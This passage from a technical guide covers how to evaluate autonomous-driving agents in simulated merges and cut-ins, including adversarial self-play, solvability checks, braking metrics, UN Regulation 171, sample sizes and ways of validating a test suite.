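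The tester also has to rule out encounters that no agent could handle. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, measured what such encounters do in training. A "teacher" network controls some of the cars and tries to make a "student" network, which controls the others, crash. The teacher's reward is

student's collisions − teacher's own collisions + β × realism,

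where the teacher's own collisions come from a second run in which it drives every car, and β sets the weight of realism. The middle term makes the encounters solvable, because the teacher loses points if it cannot avoid a crash itself. The researchers trained one student with this term and one without it:

| Student's training | Collisions in ordinary motorway scenes | Collisions in dangerous scenes |
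|---|---|---|
| With the solvability term | 0.00% | 8.78% |
| Without it | 1.75% | 2.14% |

Without the term, the student became overcautious. It avoided more crashes in the dangerous scenes, but made needless and extreme evasive manoeuvres in ordinary traffic. A tester who used only the dangerous scenes would have preferred this student. There were only a little over 100 such scenes, so the 6.6-point difference is about seven scenes. The experiment concerns training, but an unfair test could have a similar effect if developers tune their agents to pass it.

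A solvability check works only if the solver faces the same encounter as the agent. Otherwise, the teacher could make the second run easier for itself by driving less aggressively. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by replaying the dangerous cars' actions from one run in the other. They also split the teacher into two networks, one to create the danger and one to escape it. Without either safeguard, the student had collisions in 0.29% of ordinary scenes and 1.3% of dangerous ones, which again suggests overcaution.

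Suppose both cars in the merge are 5 metres long and the agent aims for a 10-metre gap behind the driver who holds course. The driver has to gain 12 + 5 + 5 + 10 = 32 metres on the agent, which takes 6.4 seconds at a speed difference of 5 m/s. The agent covers 64 metres in that time, so it can move in behind before the ramp ends. If only 50 metres of ramp were left, the agent would have to slow down first, and the tester should not expect it to merge as quickly.

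A test should not count as solvable if avoiding the crash requires harder braking than a human driver can manage. Liu and colleagues calculate the least braking that would avoid a crash in each possible cut-in and compare it with how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins. They leave out trivial cases and cases that need harder braking than any recorded driver used, then take most of their tests from the hardest cases that remain. This limit may exclude some fair tests, because the recorded drivers may never have needed to brake as hard as they could.

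### Drivers the agent has not met

Developers should keep some drivers out of training, and these should differ in kind from the training drivers, unlike the 20 new partners in Knott and colleagues' Overcooked study. For the merge, a developer could leave out every driver who waits. If the agent copes with the other four kinds of driver but gets stuck with one who waits, it has probably not learned to respond to drivers in general.

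Once the agent is finished, the tester freezes it and trains one more driver against it, as is done to measure exploitability. This driver's reward should include its own losses in a crash, and its encounters with the agent must pass the solvability check.

The number of weaknesses found depends partly on how long the opponent trains. When Zhang and colleagues froze the student, the teacher kept finding more encounters that were solvable but that the student failed, whereas the teacher's success levelled off if the student kept learning. A fair comparison of two agents therefore requires training each agent's opponent by the same amount.

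This training does not have to run on the full driving system. Zhang and colleagues trained their teacher in a simple simulator, then used the teacher without retraining to create scenes for systems that drive from simulated laser scans. After one system trained on these scenes, its collision rate on the dangerous set was 0%, compared with 58.3% after training on ordinary motorway scenes.

### Scores across drivers

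The *spread* at a start is the agent's best score across the drivers minus its worst. It measures how much the result depends on the driver. In the table it is 13 for the late cut-in and 3 for the other two agents. A small spread is not always good, because an agent that never merged would score zero with every driver and have a spread of zero.

The tester should therefore also report how far the agent falls short of the best possible score with each driver, J\*(μ) − J(π, μ). The largest shortfall is 10 for the late cut-in, 3 for the watchful agent, 3 for the agent that never merges and 0 for the probing agent. In a realistic simulator the best possible score is unknown, but a planner given the driver's behavior in advance can estimate it.

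The tester should calculate the spread at each start before averaging, because gains in some scenes can offset losses in others. PDM-Closed's average on nuPlan's difficult scenes fell by about 8 points when Peng and colleagues replaced IDM traffic with their own, but its score in individual scenes may have changed by much more.

Chance also creates spread. Suppose an agent fails one run in ten with every driver. With one run per driver, 41% of starts will include both a success and a failure, even though the driver makes no difference. The tester can reduce this effect by running each pairing several times and averaging the results before calculating the spread.

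An average over all five drivers is harder to interpret because the ranking can depend on how the drivers are weighted. With equal weights, the late cut-in averages −2.2 and the watchful agent 0.6. If half of drivers yield early, 20% yield late, 20% wait, and 10% hold course or refuse, the late cut-in averages 1.7 and the watchful agent 1.5. Testers cannot fully determine the weights from recordings, because how often drivers yield depends on how the merging car behaves. Only the separate results show that the probing agent does at least as well as the others with every driver, and so cannot rank behind them under any weights.

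### Time lost and braking imposed

A score of zero can mean either a sensible wait or a standoff. To separate them, the tester can measure

time lost = T(π, μ) − T\*(μ),

where T is the time the agent takes to get into the lane and T\* is the time a good reference planner takes from the same start with the same driver. Suppose the reference planner merges in front of the waiting driver after 3 seconds, while the watchful agent is still on the ramp when the run ends after 20. The watchful agent has lost at least 17 seconds. With the driver who holds course, the reference planner has to wait too, so that delay does not count.

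Liu and colleagues also grade how cautiously a system drives. Autoware.Universe passed their cut-in test without a collision but overreacted in 81% of cases, which a pass mark based only on collisions would not show.

The braking that a merge imposes on the driver behind is

Δv² / (2 × gap),

where Δv is the speed at which the driver is closing in. *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (2026) defines it as the constant braking that would just avoid a collision if the car in front kept its speed. If the agent moves over straight away, 12 metres ahead of a driver who is 5 m/s faster, it imposes 1.0 m/s². If it keeps its speed and moves over 1.8 seconds later, the gap has shrunk to 3 metres and it imposes 4.2 m/s². Neither merge has to end in a collision, so a collision count could treat them as equally good.

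This formula is a better measure than the simulated driver's actual braking when the driver follows IDM, which would brake at 14.8 m/s² in the 12-metre case. Testers need to state which version of the formula they use, because *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) omits the division by 2, which doubles every result. The 12-metre merge then comes to 2.1 m/s², just above the lowest of the study's thresholds for a critical event, which range from 2 to 5 m/s².

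The formula also assumes the driver reacts at once, and it gives zero when the speeds are equal, even if the gap is very short. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, deals with both problems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a lane change must not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s² to keep the gap above the distance the lane-changing car travels in one second. The calculation allows the driver behind 0.4 or 1.4 seconds to react, depending on how long the system has had that vehicle in full view.

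Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, write the rule as a minimum distance. With the longer reaction time, the merge would need

5 × 1.4 + 5² / (2 × 3) + 10 × 1 ≈ 21.2 metres.

The 12-metre merge therefore falls well short of the requirement, although it imposes only 1.0 m/s² by the simpler formula.

Mattas and colleagues also measured how hard real drivers braked. They tested cars with assisted lane changing on a motorway near Nashville, where UN Regulation 171 does not apply, and found 161 lane changes in which another test car was close behind in the new lane. In one assisted lane change, the driver behind braked at more than 3 m/s². The researchers considered that lane change unsafe and did not try to repeat it. Drivers generally braked less than a model of an attentive driver predicted, because people briefly accept short gaps after a lane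 change. The drivers behind were part of the experiment and may have expected the lane changes, so other drivers might have braked harder.

### How many runs

Suppose one agent crashes in 1% of merges with a particular driver and another in 3%. The number of independent runs each agent needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

which comes to about 765 for p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.03. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects the difference four times in five. The 1.96 sets the 5% level, so that two equally safe agents appear to differ only one time in 20. With just 100 runs each, the tester would expect one crash from one agent and three from the other, which could easily be chance. To tell 1% from 2%, each agent would need about 2,300 runs.

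These figures are for one driver. If a tester compares two equally safe agents separately on each of five drivers, at least one difference will appear significant about 23% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can correct for this with Holm's method. With five comparisons, the strongest result must be significant at the 1% level, the next at 1.25%, and so on up to 5%. Planning for the 1% level raises the number of runs from 765 to about 1,140.

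Repeating a start adds less information than using a new one. Ten runs from each of 77 starts give 770 runs, but if outcomes from the same start have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 140 independent runs. *evalci* therefore calculates clustered standard errors, which treat runs from the same start as a group.

Using the same starts for both agents helps when they find the same starts difficult. The standard error of the difference between their average scores is then

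√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages and r is the correlation between the agents' scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired version wherever it is practicable. Pairing does not change the average difference, but it removes the part of the uncertainty that comes from some starts being harder than others.

For a graded measure such as time lost, a correlation of 0.8 would cut the number of starts needed to a fifth. The reduction is smaller for collisions because they are rare. The number needed would fall from 765 to about 385 if the safer agent crashed only at starts where the other one crashed too, and would stay at 765 if their crashes were unrelated.

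Testers need another method for crashes as rare as those of human drivers, which Liu and colleagues put at three per million miles. In their simulator, other vehicles make dangerous moves more often than in real traffic, so they give each resulting crash proportionally less weight. If a move is 100 times as common in the simulator, a crash that follows it counts as one hundredth of a crash. Liu and colleagues estimated about three crashes per thousand miles for Autoware.Universe, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

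### Confirming a sample with people

Most testers can't ask people to drive 765 merges with each agent. They can concentrate the human tests on the starts where the ranking of agents changed with the simulated driver, because a mistake in the simulated drivers would matter most there.

They can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) offers a method for doing this with pass/fail results, and Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to graded scores between 0 and 1. Their measure of evidence, X, starts at 1. After each pair of runs, one with each agent, the tester updates it:

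X ← X × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)],

where r₁ is the new agent's score, r₀ is the old agent's, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets from the earlier results. The tester can declare the new agent better once X reaches 20. If it is not better, the chance of X ever getting that high is at most 5%, however often the tester checks.

If ξ stayed at 0.5 and the new agent scored 0.4 higher every time, X would grow by 20% per pair and pass 20 after 17 pairs. Snyder and colleagues needed up to 70% fewer trials than with standard fixed-size tests. Their data come from robots handling objects, so the saving could differ in driving tests. A quick result on time lost also doesn't show which agent crashes less.

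The number of people matters as well as the number of merges. The Delft experiment recorded 990 merges, but they came from only nine pairs of drivers, and merges by the same pair are not independent. For a test meant to represent many drivers, ten merges from each of 40 people would usually be more informative than 100 from each of four.

The person also has to be able to respond to each agent. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) lets a person drive by keyboard in the same simulation as an automated car, but its demonstration compares planners by replaying a recorded human drive. The replay shows how each planner reacts to an aggressive driver, but not how the driver would have reacted to each planner. To measure the driver's reactions, the person has to drive again with every planner, preferably without knowing which one it is.

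### Checking that the suite ranks agents correctly

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *SPACeR*, trained a small network by self-play to simulate traffic, with an extra reward for movements that were likely under a larger model of human driving. They then tried out this traffic on 18 self-play planners, ten that choose among many possible paths, and ten based on IDM. Each planner drove among replayed vehicles, among vehicles controlled by the learned model CAT-K (CATK in ReactSim-Bench), and among SPACeR's vehicles.

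The planners' scores in SPACeR traffic correlated less with their replay scores than their scores in CAT-K traffic did. Chang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that SPACeR's vehicles react more. They also show two scenes in which a CAT-K vehicle hits the planner's car while SPACeR's vehicle slows down in time. But scores in traffic that moved at random would also correlate poorly with replay scores. The study had no independent ranking of the planners, so it could not show which traffic ranked them most accurately.

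Some of the planners are bad by design, so they could provide part of such a ranking. One is a copy of a standard planner without its collision checks, and some of the planned reward settings for the self-play planners gave points for crashing. Any useful suite should rank the copy below the original, but this is only a minimum requirement. A high correlation across such a mixed group can come mostly from separating very bad planners from reasonable ones. A developer choosing between two good planners needs a suite that can also rank planners of similar quality.

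The tester should also check whether the suite gives consistent scores by scoring the same planners on two separate halves of the starts and correlating the results. If the halves correlate at 0.7, even a perfect outside ranking would typically correlate with the scores from either half at no more than about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7). A low correlation with replay could therefore come from too few runs. The best outside ranking would come from people driving with a sample of the planners.

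### Where replay still helps, and what the rest costs

Replay remains the best way to catch regressions, which are faults that a software update introduces. The recorded traffic is the same before and after the update, so if a deterministic planner starts to brake late in a scene it used to handle well, the update is responsible. The other drivers do not need to be realistic for this. Replay also suits tests of perception and the tests of path prediction and sudden hazards described earlier.

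A fuller suite takes more computing. With the five drivers and the one trained last, 765 runs each come to 4,590 runs per agent for a single kind of merge, compared with 765 under replay. Simulating the traffic can take little time. On one graphics processor, Chang and colleagues ran 211.8 eight-second scenes per second with SPACeR and 22.5 with SMART, so the traffic for 4,590 runs would take about 22 seconds with SPACeR or three and a half minutes with SMART. Training SPACeR's network took one to two days.

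Running a complete driving system is much slower. Liu and colleagues' 3,500 laps took about 936 hours on several cloud servers, even though they skipped perception and gave Autoware.Universe the exact positions of everything around it. They also drove a real car on an empty test track among simulated vehicles that could react to it. This avoids the danger of staging near misses with other real cars but requires a track, a car and a crew. A developer could replay recordings after every software change, run the full set of simulated drivers before each release, and save the track and human drivers for encounters where the ranking of agents depends on which simulated driver they face.
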